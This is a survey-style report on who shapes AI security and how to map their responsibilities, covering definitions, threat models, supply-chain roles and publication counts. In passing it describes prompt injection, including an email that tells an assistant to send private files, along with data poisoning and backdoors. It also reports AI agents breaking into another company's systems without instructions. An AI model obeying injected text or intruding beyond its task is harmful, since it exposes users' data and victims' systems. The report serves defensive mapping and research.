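# The actors who shape AI security and how to map their responsibilities

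## What AI security means and what kinds of actors work on it

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence systems against attack. It covers the system, its training data and its weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it behaves. Much of the work is ordinary computer security, such as controlling who can log in, patching software and monitoring the network. Some of it is new because a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from a programmer's rules, so an attacker can change what it does without changing its code. Universities, AI companies, security firms, government agencies and standards committees all publish on the subject, but they define its scope differently, so anyone mapping the field has to settle on a scope first.

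### Two definitions and five cases

The narrower definition comes from *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, a review by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned from Queen's University Belfast. The review ties AI security to the properties that computer security has traditionally protected: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and behaviour stay as their owner intended) and availability (the system keeps working). It also requires an attacker who intends the harm. The definition excludes models that give biased or unreliable answers when nobody has interfered with them, as well as the use of AI to defend ordinary computer networks.

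*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines AI security as everything that arises where cybersecurity and AI meet. This includes protecting model weights, but also testing whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, AI tools for defenders, and using security techniques to contain AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with their own access to tools and computers. It excludes AI's wider role in national security strategy. Three of the twelve authors work at Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI laboratories and governments, and a fourth co-founded a start-up that makes monitoring tools for agents. The paper discloses these ties at length. They don't make the definition wrong, but such companies could benefit from a broad definition because it expands their market.

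Five cases show where the two part company.

| Case | Strict definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Inside | Inside |
| An attacker poisons the training data | Inside | Inside |
| An attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads (prompt injection) | Inside | Inside |
| Someone uses AI to find bugs in ordinary software | Outside | Inside |
| AI agents break into another company's systems without instructions to do so | Outside, on a plain reading | Inside |

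Stealing a model's weights is a breach of confidentiality, and Gekker and colleagues put the research investment behind such weights in the billions of dollars. A thief can break into a server and copy the file, or send the model many questions and train an imitation on the answers. In DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), consultants at Grant Thornton and researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University classify a weakness as an AI vulnerability if it exists only because of the AI, and as a software vulnerability if it would exist anyway. By that rule, the server break-in exploits a software vulnerability even though the stolen asset is an AI model. Responsibility would therefore fall to the ordinary IT security team on a map arranged by vulnerability, but to whoever built the model on a map arranged by asset.

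*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, defines poisoning as malicious data that someone introduces into a training set to compromise how the system performs or behaves. Under this strict definition, which depends on intent, the same bad data included by accident would be a quality problem rather than poisoning. In practice, a developer may not be able to tell which it is until an investigation is over. ETSI warns that poisoning is likely to be discovered only after training, if at all, and therefore requires developers to record where their public training data came from.

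Prompt injection works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text. An attacker can write an email that instructs an assistant to send out private files, and the assistant may comply. This is a deliberate attack that breaches confidentiality, so it meets the strict definition used by Martinez del Rincon and colleagues. But their search of publications from 2013 to 2023 was likely to miss it, because the search terms came from an older literature ("poisoning attacks", "membership inference") and did not include prompt injection. By 2025, ETSI listed prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software.

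AI can find bugs in software that contains no AI, such as a payroll program. If a defender is looking for them, the work is AI for cyber security, which the Belfast team excluded by name. If an attacker is looking, the target is not an AI system. When the software does run an AI model, the target qualifies no matter how the attacker found the bug. A map that leaves out attacks on ordinary software would miss a problem that public agencies now give a good deal of attention. In its *Cyber chief* announcement of November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that cheap technology had left UK organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits old weaknesses. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

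AI agents that break into systems without being told to, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, are the hardest to classify. The strict definition requires someone who meant harm, and no person did in this case. Treating the agent as the attacker would mean attributing malice to software, and the definition gives no guidance on that because it is drawn from literature up to 2023. Either way, the victim's security team has to deal with an intruder. Gekker and colleagues include such cases because they regard agents as a possible source of attack in their own right.

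A map can record these differences without choosing a single definition. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at Oxford sorts work under three labels: security of AI, AI for security, and AI-enabled threats. These labels fit the first four cases well, but the fifth needs its own, because the centre describes AI-enabled threats as involving a threat actor whom AI makes more capable. A much wider definition is probably a mistake. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) also includes misuse of AI, its effects on individuals and society, fairness, and explainability, and at that breadth most people who study AI's harms count as AI security actors. The strict definition is a better core for the map, with other work added under separate labels, because every case it covers involves an identifiable AI system that someone owns and can protect.

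### From image classifiers to agents

The definitions differ partly because they come from different periods. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues date the field from 2013, when, by their account, the first academic paper on adversarial attacks against machine learning appeared. Early researchers worked largely on classifiers, programs that label images, and showed that a change too slight for a person to notice could produce the wrong label. The model in those studies was a small part of a larger product and did one narrow job, such as recognising images or spotting fraud. Gekker and colleagues trace the change to large language models, saying it began with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and accelerated from 2023. A single model could now support a company's customer service, software development and data analysis, so one compromise might spread through all of them. Agents with access to real infrastructure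 followed. The meaning of "AI security" broadened to include these developments, but the older usage remained alongside the newer one.

### What the attacker knows and wants

However broadly AI security is defined, a claim that a system is secure means little unless it is clear whom the system is secure against. Researchers specify this in a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know about the target, how much access they have and how much damage they could do.

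In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and any defences around it. This makes attacks much easier to construct, since the attacker can work out on their own machine which change to an input will have the most effect. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues call the setting unrealistic. That seems fair for a model that a company offers only through a paid service, but less fair for the many models whose weights anyone may download, or for a model whose weights have been stolen.

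In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and has to infer everything else about the model from repeated queries. Slowing those queries is therefore a defence, and ETSI gives rate limits as an example of the controls that developers must apply when they open a model to outside customers. Researchers call an attack "grey-box" when the attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

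The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning happens during training. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Evasion happens when the system is in use and an attacker alters an input to get a wrong answer, as with the early image classifiers. Other attacks are used to obtain confidential information. Model extraction copies the model through its answers, model inversion recovers sensitive information about the training data, and membership inference establishes whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in that data.

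### Roles along the supply chain

The organisation that suffers an attack is often not the one that built the model. A developer creates or adapts a model or AI system. A deployer puts it to use in a product or workplace. An infrastructure provider supplies the computing, usually from a cloud, to train and run the model. A user works with the result, as an employee or a consumer. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a bank that trains its own fraud detector and runs it on live payments is both developer and deployer. ETSI calls deployers "system operators". It notes that they can be deployers under the European Union's AI Act, but can also become "providers", the Act's term for those who put a system on the market, if they modify the system.

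Lists of roles differ in ways that affect a map of responsibilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses seven types of actor, including infrastructure providers. ETSI has five groups: developers, system operators, end-users, data custodians (who control permissions and the integrity of data) and affected entities, who may never interact with the system. ETSI has no group for cloud companies and instead covers them through a recommendation that their customers write contracts that support compliance. A map that copies ETSI's list will leave out the firms whose machines store the model weights.

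### Kinds of actor, and what their output obliges anyone to do

Many of the organisations that shape AI security are outside the supply chain. Universities look for attacks and defences. Security firms test systems and give advice for a fee. Governments commission studies and propose laws, and regulators enforce them. Standards bodies agree technical requirements by committee. The non-profits include MITRE, which keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, and OWASP, which publishes lists of the main threats to machine-learning systems and language models. AI companies are part of the supply chain as developers, but they also publish research and advice.

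Earlier attempts to sort these bodies are only partly useful. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues place non-profits within industry, and group a security agency's advice with the EU's AI Act under government. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI_TC); Global Ecosystem* (2024), a draft inventory, uses six groups, ranging from standards forums to conferences and historical collections, and notes that insularity among the bodies is common. Neither scheme separates bodies that can compel from those that can only advise. To tell them apart, one has to look at what each body produces.

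Research isn't binding, so a paper that shows how to break a defence gives the defence's maker a reason to repair it but no duty to do so. Guidance is published advice, and is binding only if a law or contract refers to it. ETSI's standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to conform, or that a customer or a law requires to. The dated obligations in the ETSI document apply to national standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

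A test produces evidence about one system at one time. Someone may have a duty to run the test without having a duty to fix the problems it finds. The ETSI standard requires developers to assess the security of every model they release, but only recommends using independent testers. Unlike tests and standards, law binds people who never agreed to it, and they can be punished for breaking it.

One set of recommendations has taken several of these forms. The NCSC and partner agencies published guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023. DSIT based a voluntary code of practice on them in 2024 and proposed to take it to a global standards body. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and the European Standard that December. None of these steps by itself created a legal duty for companies.

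### Technical authorities

The NCSC is also the clearest example of a technical authority, a public body whose expert security advice a government treats as authoritative. It was set up in 2016 and is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The NCSC says it combined parts of GCHQ, the security service MI5 and other parts of government into a single national authority.

Despite its standing, the NCSC states that it has no regulatory responsibilities and that mandating a level of security is not its job. Its *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* is a tool for judging how well organisations that run essential services manage cyber risk. An assessor using it makes 41 separate judgements against criteria that the NCSC wrote, but the oversight body in each sector decides how many of the 41 a given operator has to satisfy. Telecoms is similar: in the *Joint statement from Ofcom and the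 National Cyber Security Centre*, the NCSC supplies expert advice and Ofcom, the communications regulator, exercises the powers.

The agency does have duties of its own. Under the UK's network security regulations, it must monitor incidents, give early warning, and respond to incidents that regulators report, according to guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. A technical authority can therefore have obligations without the power to impose any, so a map needs separate columns for obligations and powers.

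### Who needs a map, and how to make one

A funder wants to find security work that nobody else is paying for. An official needs to know which public body already has power over a problem before proposing a new body. The head of security at a company that buys AI needs to know what the vendor has to protect, what the company's own staff are responsible for, and whom to call when something goes wrong. Many such companies have little knowledge or process to build on. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment. The five companies interviewed for DSIT either did not know what AI they were running and what risks it carried, or knew but lacked the expertise to assess those risks.

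Mapping responsibility for AI security takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before. The first is to define what counts as AI security and label the borderline cases. The next is to count what each kind of actor publishes, which measures its visibility but reveals little about how much protection it provides. The third is to describe what each actor produces and what rewards it for doing so. The fourth is to list the security tasks and assign responsibility for each. Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility into capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). A fourth entry records who actually does the work, which needs separate evidence. The map then has to be checked against real incidents, because they may show that nobody was doing a task that looked covered on paper. The last step is to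 rank the gaps. A task is a gap unless at least one actor both has a duty to do it and demonstrably does it.

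## Counting who publishes research and guidance

Once a map has a scope, the easiest evidence to collect about who works on AI security is a count of publications. Such a count names organisations and gives percentages, but the percentages depend on choices that the final table doesn't show. In recent counts of AI research in general, the share of papers with company authors ranges from about a tenth to more than a third. Much of that gap comes from which papers the researchers collected and how they handled authors whose employer was missing from the record.

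### From a definition to a percentage

The work has seven steps: fix the definition and period, choose databases, search them, filter the results, code each author's affiliation, count, and check.

The choice of definition can change the total more than any of the factors discussed below. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research practice, collected 72 papers on language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. It included both papers that test the security or safety of the models and papers that use the models for security work. It classes 24 of them as work on the security of language models and 14 as work on the safety of generative AI. Nearly all the others use a model to find bugs, repair them or write safer code, which the strict definition leaves out. Applying that definition would remove almost half the sample, or two thirds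 if the safety papers were also excluded.

Counting publications over a long period shows a trend, but vocabulary changes during that time, as it did with prompt injection. A count that covers only a short, recent period misses work that databases have not yet added. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, keeps a collection of more than 280 million articles, and the collection's *Documentation* lists incomplete data for recent years among the main limitations.

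Subscription databases such as Scopus and Web of Science hold orderly records of journals and established conferences, but they are weaker on preprints, which are papers posted online before review. This matters in a fast-moving subject. In a neighbouring field, *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) drew 83 of its 227 studies (37%) from the preprint server arXiv. Open databases such as OpenAlex include preprints and let anyone repeat the search, but many of their records lack affiliations. Researchers can instead collect affiliations from the papers themselves, though this is laborious. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) did this in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* for 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, because the databases omitted some of those papers and recorded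 others inaccurately.

A trained classifier can catch papers with unfamiliar words that a keyword list would miss, but its mistakes are harder to spot than the gaps in a list anyone can read. ETO reports that 73% of the articles picked by its AI safety research classifier were relevant, and that the classifier found 80% of the relevant articles. At those rates, if 1,000 articles were relevant, a classifier would return about 1,100, including nearly 300 irrelevant ones, and miss about 200 relevant ones. The total would look right, but a ranking of institutions based on it could be badly off. The human labels behind the classifier were also uncertain, since two readers agreed on only 75% of a shared sample of 256 articles.

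Most searches return more papers than a team can read, so the team has to decide which to exclude. Keeping only prestigious venues gives a manageable set of reviewed work and suits fields that publish in a few places, but research on AI agents for security is spread across many. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) found its 100 papers in 73 venues, 58 of which supplied one paper each. Three leading conferences, USENIX Security, NeurIPS and ICML, supplied ten between them. A citation threshold tends to exclude new papers, which haven't had time to collect citations. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) started from 1,634 records, read 313 in full and kept 116. It required 20 citations for preprints up to December 2024 and waived the rule for later ones. Of the 44 papers it kept from January 2025 onwards, only 18 would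 have met the threshold.

Coding an affiliation means deciding which organisation an author belongs to and what kind of organisation that is. Several recent studies rely on the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public register that gives each institution an identifier and a type, such as education, company or government. Researchers can code familiar names this way with little effort, but people have to sort the rest. Yamauchi and Katsurai had four people spend about 35 hours on 1,842 institutions for which three automatic methods gave conflicting results. Studies also need a rule for authors with two employers. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) uses the first affiliation listed, so a professor who also works for a company counts as an academic if the university comes first.

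Whole counting gives every organisation on a paper one full credit. ETO's *Documentation* for its public dashboard, the Research Almanac, gives the example of a paper by one author in Texas and one in Tokyo, which counts once for the United States and once for Japan. Fractional counting divides the credit, so a paper with three university authors and one company author adds 0.75 to universities and 0.25 to companies. Whole counting better shows who took part, but its shares add up to more than 100%. Fractional shares add up to 100%, but the method assumes that every author contributed equally, which is rarely true.

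Checking takes the least time and is easy to skip. It means adding up the columns, coding a sample a second time, and comparing the result with another count. The count that the UK government commissioned shows how much these checks can reveal.

### The Belfast count, by document and by author

Martinez del Rincon and colleagues published their study in May 2024. Its figures end with 2023 and are now out of date, but the study is still worth examining because it counted guidance as well as research, which few others have tried.

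The team searched Scopus and Web of Science with 30 keywords, favouring Scopus because its coverage was nearly 60% broader. It kept papers from prominent machine-learning and security venues and from other top-quartile journals. To find publications from industry, government and standards bodies, it ran three searches on Google and Google Scholar, each combining the phrase "AI security" with words such as "white papers", "standards" or "tools". The team selected 415 of about 18,000 publications for analysis.

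| Type of document | Number | Share of 415 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 323 | 78% |
| Standards documents | 41 | 10% |
| Industry reports and white papers | 31 | 7% |
| Government documents | 20 | 5% |

The rows sort documents by where they appeared, so a conference paper written entirely at Google sits in the first row. Affiliations show who wrote the 323 papers. Academic institutions contributed to 91% of them (about 294) and wrote 70% (about 226) without outside partners. Industry contributed to 26% (about 84). Adding industry's 31 reports to those 84 papers gives 115, or 28% of all 415 documents, which is the share the study gives for industry. Industry therefore accounts for 7% of the literature by type of document and 28% by participation.

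The study doesn't state how many papers had both academic and industrial authors, but its percentages give a range. Academics took part in 91% of the papers and industry in 26%, which adds up to 117%, so at least 17% must have had both. The overlap can't exceed 21%, because academics wrote 70% of the papers by themselves. Between 55 and 68 papers were therefore joint work. Subtracting 91% from 100% to find industry's share would give only 9% and leave out most of the papers industry contributed to.

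Large technology companies wrote 5% of the papers on their own, which is about 16. Of these, the study attributes 50% to Google DeepMind, 25% to Microsoft and 13% to OpenAI. Those shares probably represent eight, four and two papers, so one more paper from OpenAI would have raised its share by about five points.

### How the count misleads

The uneven search is the most serious problem. Thirty keywords in two research databases will find far more than three Google searches built around one phrase, which could easily miss a company report that discusses "model robustness" without using the words "AI security". The ratio of 323 academic papers to 20 government documents therefore reflects search effort as well as output. A reader can notice this from the methods section alone, by checking whether every kind of actor went through the same search. Even an equal search would count a conference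 paper the same as an international standard that a committee spent years drafting.

The venue filter affects the total and also the finding by Martinez del Rincon and colleagues that academic papers contain almost no practical guidance. They note that leading venues expect theoretical contributions, and that work on recommendations for business and policy tends to appear in smaller journals or as white papers. Their filter therefore removed most of the places where academics would have published guidance. They acknowledge that this may have affected the finding, and say the Google search partly made up for it.

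The study searched only in English, so it missed an unknown amount of work, probably most of it Chinese. Even so, mainland Chinese and Hong Kong institutions hold nine of the top 25 places in its ranking of universities and institutes, so the missing papers could well change the order.

That order is also unreliable because the ranking treats some systems of several campuses as single universities. The University of Illinois comes first with 17 papers, followed by Carnegie Mellon with 15, then the University of California, Tsinghua and Zhejiang with 14 each. Illinois and California are both multi-campus systems, as is Texas, but Wisconsin–Madison is listed as a single campus. Readers can spot this problem by checking whether a list mixes system names with campus names. Parts of one organisation can also be counted separately. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that two institutes of the Chinese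 Academy of Sciences appeared as separate organisations because ROR gives each its own entry.

Categories can hide an actor altogether. NIST is a US government agency, but the study lists it among the standards bodies. Moving the three NIST documents in its tables to the government category would cut standards from 41 to 38 and raise government from 20 to 23. That hardly changes the overall picture, but it adds 15% to the government total. Without the move, anyone using the table to see what the US government contributes would find very little. One of the three documents is about how people perceive privacy in smart homes, which isn't AI security under the study's own definition.

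The tables list 35 standards documents, nine of which were still unpublished. Two ETSI reports date from January and February 2024, after the cut-off. *Traceability of AI Models* appears both as a finished ETSI report and as an early draft. Among industry's tools, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox appears under both IBM and the Linux Foundation. The company ranking adds up to about 79 entries, assuming one paper for each firm listed without a number, but 84 papers with industrial authors should produce at least 84. Huawei is missing from the ranking, although the text lists it among the companies that published alone.

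These errors do not overturn the finding that universities wrote most of the papers, but together they make a difference of two or three papers between institutions meaningless. Outsiders cannot correct the figures because the reference list includes only works cited in the text and omits most of the 323 papers.

A search of public documents will not find unpublished work. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues say that public sources may not reflect what industry can do, how widely it has deployed defences, or how often attacks happen. In a count like this, a company that spends heavily on protecting its models but publishes nothing about it looks the same as one that does nothing.

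### Newer counts

Nobody appears to have repeated this count for 2024 to 2026 with papers, company reports, standards and government documents together. The available counts cover research papers, and each lacks some of the information needed to map the actors.

The largest count comes from ETO. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes how ETO extended its dashboard to 2024 and added a page on attacks against machine learning. That page, *adversarial machine learning*, credits authors in China with 8,984 articles between 2019 and 2024, or 27% of the total, which implies a total of about 33,000. The United States has 6,064 (18%), India 3,848 (12%) and the United Kingdom 1,405 (4%). Annual output more than doubled in China over the period and fell by 9% in the United States, although American articles averaged more citations, 43 against 26 for Chinese ones.

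The leading names differ sharply from the Belfast list.

| Martinez del Rincon and colleagues: universities | ETO: research organisations | Martinez del Rincon and colleagues: companies | ETO: companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Illinois (17) | Chinese Academy of Sciences (545) | Google (14) | Microsoft (140) |
| Carnegie Mellon (15) | Tsinghua (384) | IBM (10) | Tencent (128) |
| University of California (14) | University of Chinese Academy of Sciences (355) | Microsoft (9) | Alibaba (125) |
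| Tsinghua (14) | Zhejiang (341) | Alibaba (5) | IBM (120) |

No American institution is in ETO's top ten, even when the ranking covers only the most-cited tenth of articles. Merged campuses and the later dates explain some of the difference. Whole counting also favours related institutions whose staff write together or list both employers, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university hold two of ETO's top three places.

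The venue filter probably matters most for companies. ETO's ten most prolific companies have 836 credits, or at most 2.5% of 33,000 articles. The ten leading companies in the Belfast study have 57, or up to 18% of its papers. Large companies seem to publish much more heavily in prestigious venues than elsewhere, so counting only those venues makes industry's share look larger than it is across the whole literature. Whether that is a distortion depends on the purpose, and the smaller sample may well be better for tracing influential ideas.

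ETO excludes articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract, so its figures probably understate China's lead. It also warns that military and commercial research may never be made public. The total also depends on how the field is defined. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put research on AI safety at about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, using a definition that includes unwanted bias and explainability as well as robustness.

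For 2025 and 2026, the most current source is a list that researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo update every week. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, had for years kept a list of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. When he stopped updating it in September 2025, the Waseda group trained a classifier on its 13,697 entries and used it to continue the list, as Waseda University's *New pages* explains. By 1 September 2026 the new list had 2,806 papers, about 56 a week. It names authors without their employers, so it can't show which organisations are doing the work, but a new count could start from it. Errors are easy to find. The classifier gave a 73% score to a paper on using machine learning in web firewalls, which is AI for security, and 71% to one on detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil.

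Counts by topic are also unsettled. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues roughly estimated that 29% of papers mainly exposed risks and 71% proposed solutions. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) instead finds that attack papers outnumber defence papers in areas that include speech recognition, membership inference and language models. The field may have shifted between the two studies, but the Belfast search was likely to return many defence papers because 12 of its 30 keywords describe defensive techniques. These include homomorphic encryption and differential privacy, which have large literatures of their own.

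### Who writes AI research in general

Studies of AI research as a whole examine affiliations in more detail, and their methods would also work for security research. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence category from 2021 to 2025, about 127,000. They took affiliations from OpenAlex, or from the web version of the paper when OpenAlex had no record. The language model GPT-4o-mini then labelled each paper academic, industry, mixed or unknown. When it found no recognisable institution, a second pass checked the authors' email domains, which raised accuracy on 100 hand-checked papers from 87% to 93%. Labelling the whole collection cost $19.62.

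Even so, more than a third of the 2025 papers remained unknown. Maganur and Kejriwal read 50 unknown papers from each year and divided the rest in the proportions they found.

| Papers from 2025 | As first labelled | After dividing up the unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 18,335 | 28,541 |
| Industry only | 2,594 | 3,911 |
| Mixed | 7,441 | 12,380 |
| Unknown | 16,462 | 0 |

Companies took part in 10,035 of the papers as first labelled, which is 22% of all papers or 35% of those with a known affiliation. The 22% is wrong as an estimate of participation because it counts every paper with an unknown affiliation as one without a company. After the adjustment, the figure is 36%, the same as in 2021, so companies kept their share while the yearly total more than tripled. The adjusted figure is better but rests on a small sample. In 2025, 30% of the 50 sampled papers were mixed, and the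 true proportion could plausibly be 13 points higher or lower, a difference of about 2,000 papers either way.

To judge how much universities and companies work together, Maganur and Kejriwal compare the share of mixed papers, which have both academic and industry authors, with the share expected by chance. Suppose a fraction *a* of all authors are academics and a fraction *c* work for companies, and that papers draw their authors at random. A paper with *k* authors is all academic with probability *a*^*k* and all industry with probability *c*^*k*, so it is mixed with probability 1 − *a*^*k* − *c*^*k*. (The published formula has another term for authors of unknown type, but it is zero under the paper's definitions.) The yearly figures imply that about 72% of authors are academics and 28% work in industry, so by chance about 40% of two-author papers and about 80% of five-author papers would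 be mixed. The collaboration index is the actual share of mixed papers divided by the average probability of being mixed, so a value of 1 means that the two groups work together as often as expected by chance.

The monthly index ranged from about 0.23 to 0.37, or from 0.33 to 0.47 after the unknown papers were divided up. It dropped to 0.006 in December 2025. The paper attributes this drop to incomplete data, with only 12 mixed papers among more than 3,000, and excludes the month from its trend analysis.

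Maganur and Kejriwal take the low values as a sign of "institutional silos", and suggest that the cost of computing may keep most universities out of industrial projects. The index can't support that much, because people tend to write papers with colleagues at their own institution. Any field with laboratories will therefore score well below 1, whatever computing costs. The trend is more informative, because this habit affects every year alike. The index stayed flat in machine learning and computational linguistics, and rose modestly in human-computer interaction. This is some evidence that collaboration didn't deepen as the field grew, but it doesn't show why.

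Other studies find different shares in different samples. Yamauchi and Katsurai identified 1,919 joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI between 2010 and 2023, about 9% of the total. In most years, about 80% of the joint papers had an academic as first author. Zhao and colleagues examined 17,783 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2000 and 2022, but counted affiliations instead of papers. Of the 71,046 affiliations, 70% belonged to educational institutions and 20% to companies. Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors* uses OpenAlex data up to 2025 and finds companies on only a small minority of AI articles. Poleg excludes articles with no identified institution, which avoids the 22% mistake, and cautions that OpenAlex can revise its older records, so the same chart may look different next year.

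These studies don't keep government as a separate category, which is a defect for mapping AI security. Maganur and Kejriwal instruct their model to treat government and military email domains as academic. Yamauchi and Katsurai count everything except companies as academic. Zhao and colleagues find that government bodies account for 1.3% of affiliations and non-profits for 2.8%, then reasonably drop both because their study is about universities and companies. Anyone using the method for a map that includes technical authorities will have to restore the missing categories.

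### A specification for repeating the count

Software can now do much of the collecting. ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex overlay describes existing labels for works relevant to AI, cybersecurity or AI safety. Papers labelled as relevant to both AI and cybersecurity would make a good starting set, though many will be about using AI to defend ordinary networks, and someone has to separate those out. Most of the budget should go on hand-checking and on searching for guidance as thoroughly as for papers.

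| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Definition | Count attacks on AI systems and defences against them, including prompt injection and attacks on agents. Label AI for security and AI-enabled threats separately, outside the headline total. |
| Period | Use 1 January 2024 to 30 June 2026, record the download date, and mark 2026 as provisional. |
| Sources for papers | Combine OpenAlex, arXiv and the websites of the main AI and security conferences. Merge a preprint with its published version. |
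| Sources for guidance | Draw up a list of companies, agencies, standards bodies and non-profits before searching. Go through each one's own publications page for the whole period. |
| Language | Search in English and Chinese at least, and report each separately. |
| Search terms | Combine the older vocabulary with the new. Test the search on 200 papers already known to be relevant, and revise it until it finds at least 180. |
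| Filter | Remove only duplicates and irrelevant items. Record venue and citations as columns, so that a reader can apply either filter and see what changes. |
| Affiliations | Record every affiliation of every author, with both campus and parent institution. Keep government, technical authorities, standards bodies and non-profits apart, and allow two labels for a body such as NIST. |
| Unknowns | Show how many there are. Hand-check 400 of them, which brings the margin of error to about five points. |
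| Counting | Give whole and fractional counts for papers. Report guidance separately, by document type, and count a standard once however many drafts it has. |
| Checks | Have two people code the same tenth of the records and publish how often they agree. Publish the full list of documents. |

The list of organisations should start from those that build, sell, run, test or regulate AI systems, because a list of bodies already known for their publications would only confirm their reputations. Organisations that have published nothing should stay in the results with a count of zero.

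## Universities: what they study and what rewards them

Universities take part in most published research on AI security. In much of this work, researchers present a new attack or defence, test it in a laboratory on public datasets and well-known models, and post prototype code in a research repository. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had deployed the defences in the papers they read. Some researchers package their code as toolboxes, but using these still takes expert knowledge of AI. Most of the papers dealt only with image recognition, where attacks are simple to generate but the results don't carry over to other applications. Few covered how to develop, deploy or monitor a system securely.

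### What earns credit

Academics build careers on papers at selective conferences, where reviewers look for something new. Zhang argues that this favours papers about attacks. An attack paper needs to show only that one system failed under one set of conditions, while a defence paper has to convince reviewers that the method will work across many models and datasets, and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much slower or less useful. Each new model also gives researchers a new target to attack and write about.

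Attacks are also often cheaper to study than defenses. Zhang cites a review of attacks that recover a neural network from physical measurements of the hardware it runs on. Researchers can carry out these attacks in a laboratory with off-the-shelf equipment, but preventing them may require new hardware, which a university can't install in somebody else's product.

To measure the imbalance, Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews and found 644 attacks and 518 defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on which reviews are included. One review, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Another, on mathematically guaranteed defences, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the ratio across all 16 reviews is 1.4 to 1. Leaving out the first of these two reviews lowers that ratio to 1.1, and leaving out the second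 instead raises it to 1.9.

In Zhang's comparison of venues, security venues published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defences, while AI venues published 332 and 297. NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, had more defences than attacks, but computer vision conferences had far more attacks. These figures can't show whether reviewers at security venues prefer attack papers or researchers submit more of them. Either way, anyone mapping the field who reads only security conference papers will underestimate academic work on defence.

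University researchers are also freer than companies to publish bad news. They have no product to protect, and a flaw in a famous company's system makes a strong paper. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found that almost no company had reported attacks on deployed AI systems. One of the few exceptions came from Google DeepMind and concerned ChatGPT, a competitor's product.

Guidance and upkeep earn much less credit. Advice for practitioners tends to appear in less prestigious places, and someone who keeps a defence working through three years of model updates has done useful work but may have no new result to submit. Zhang wants better rewards for defence research but doesn't propose specific ones, and concedes that some areas may lack engineering rather than papers. Organisations may pass over a published defence because it slows the system down or needs different hardware.

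### Attackers on paper and in practice

Martinez del Rincon and colleagues considered many of the threat models in academic papers unrealistic. White-box attacks appeared in 60% of the papers, and 25% assumed an attacker who could easily interfere with training. The team found no evaluations on systems in real use, though a handful of studies used realistic testbeds or simulators. Judging how far the assumptions are from practice also requires knowing what outsiders can reach in real systems.

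*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems, recruited through social media, personal contacts and online groups for AI engineers. Between April and July 2023, the participants answered an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions, though 70 answered only part of it. The researchers asked whether outsiders could access a system's training data, send the system inputs, see its outputs or obtain its weights, then compared the answers with what six well-studied attacks require. The table gives four of the results.

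| Attack | What the attacker must be able to reach | Respondents whose systems allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Inputs and weights | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs, without the weights | 34.6% |
| Backdoor placed in the training data | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Model stealing through queries | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |

All six attacks were possible against some of the systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had more access than these companies allowed. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that much of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. Most took a smaller share, a larger one, or none.

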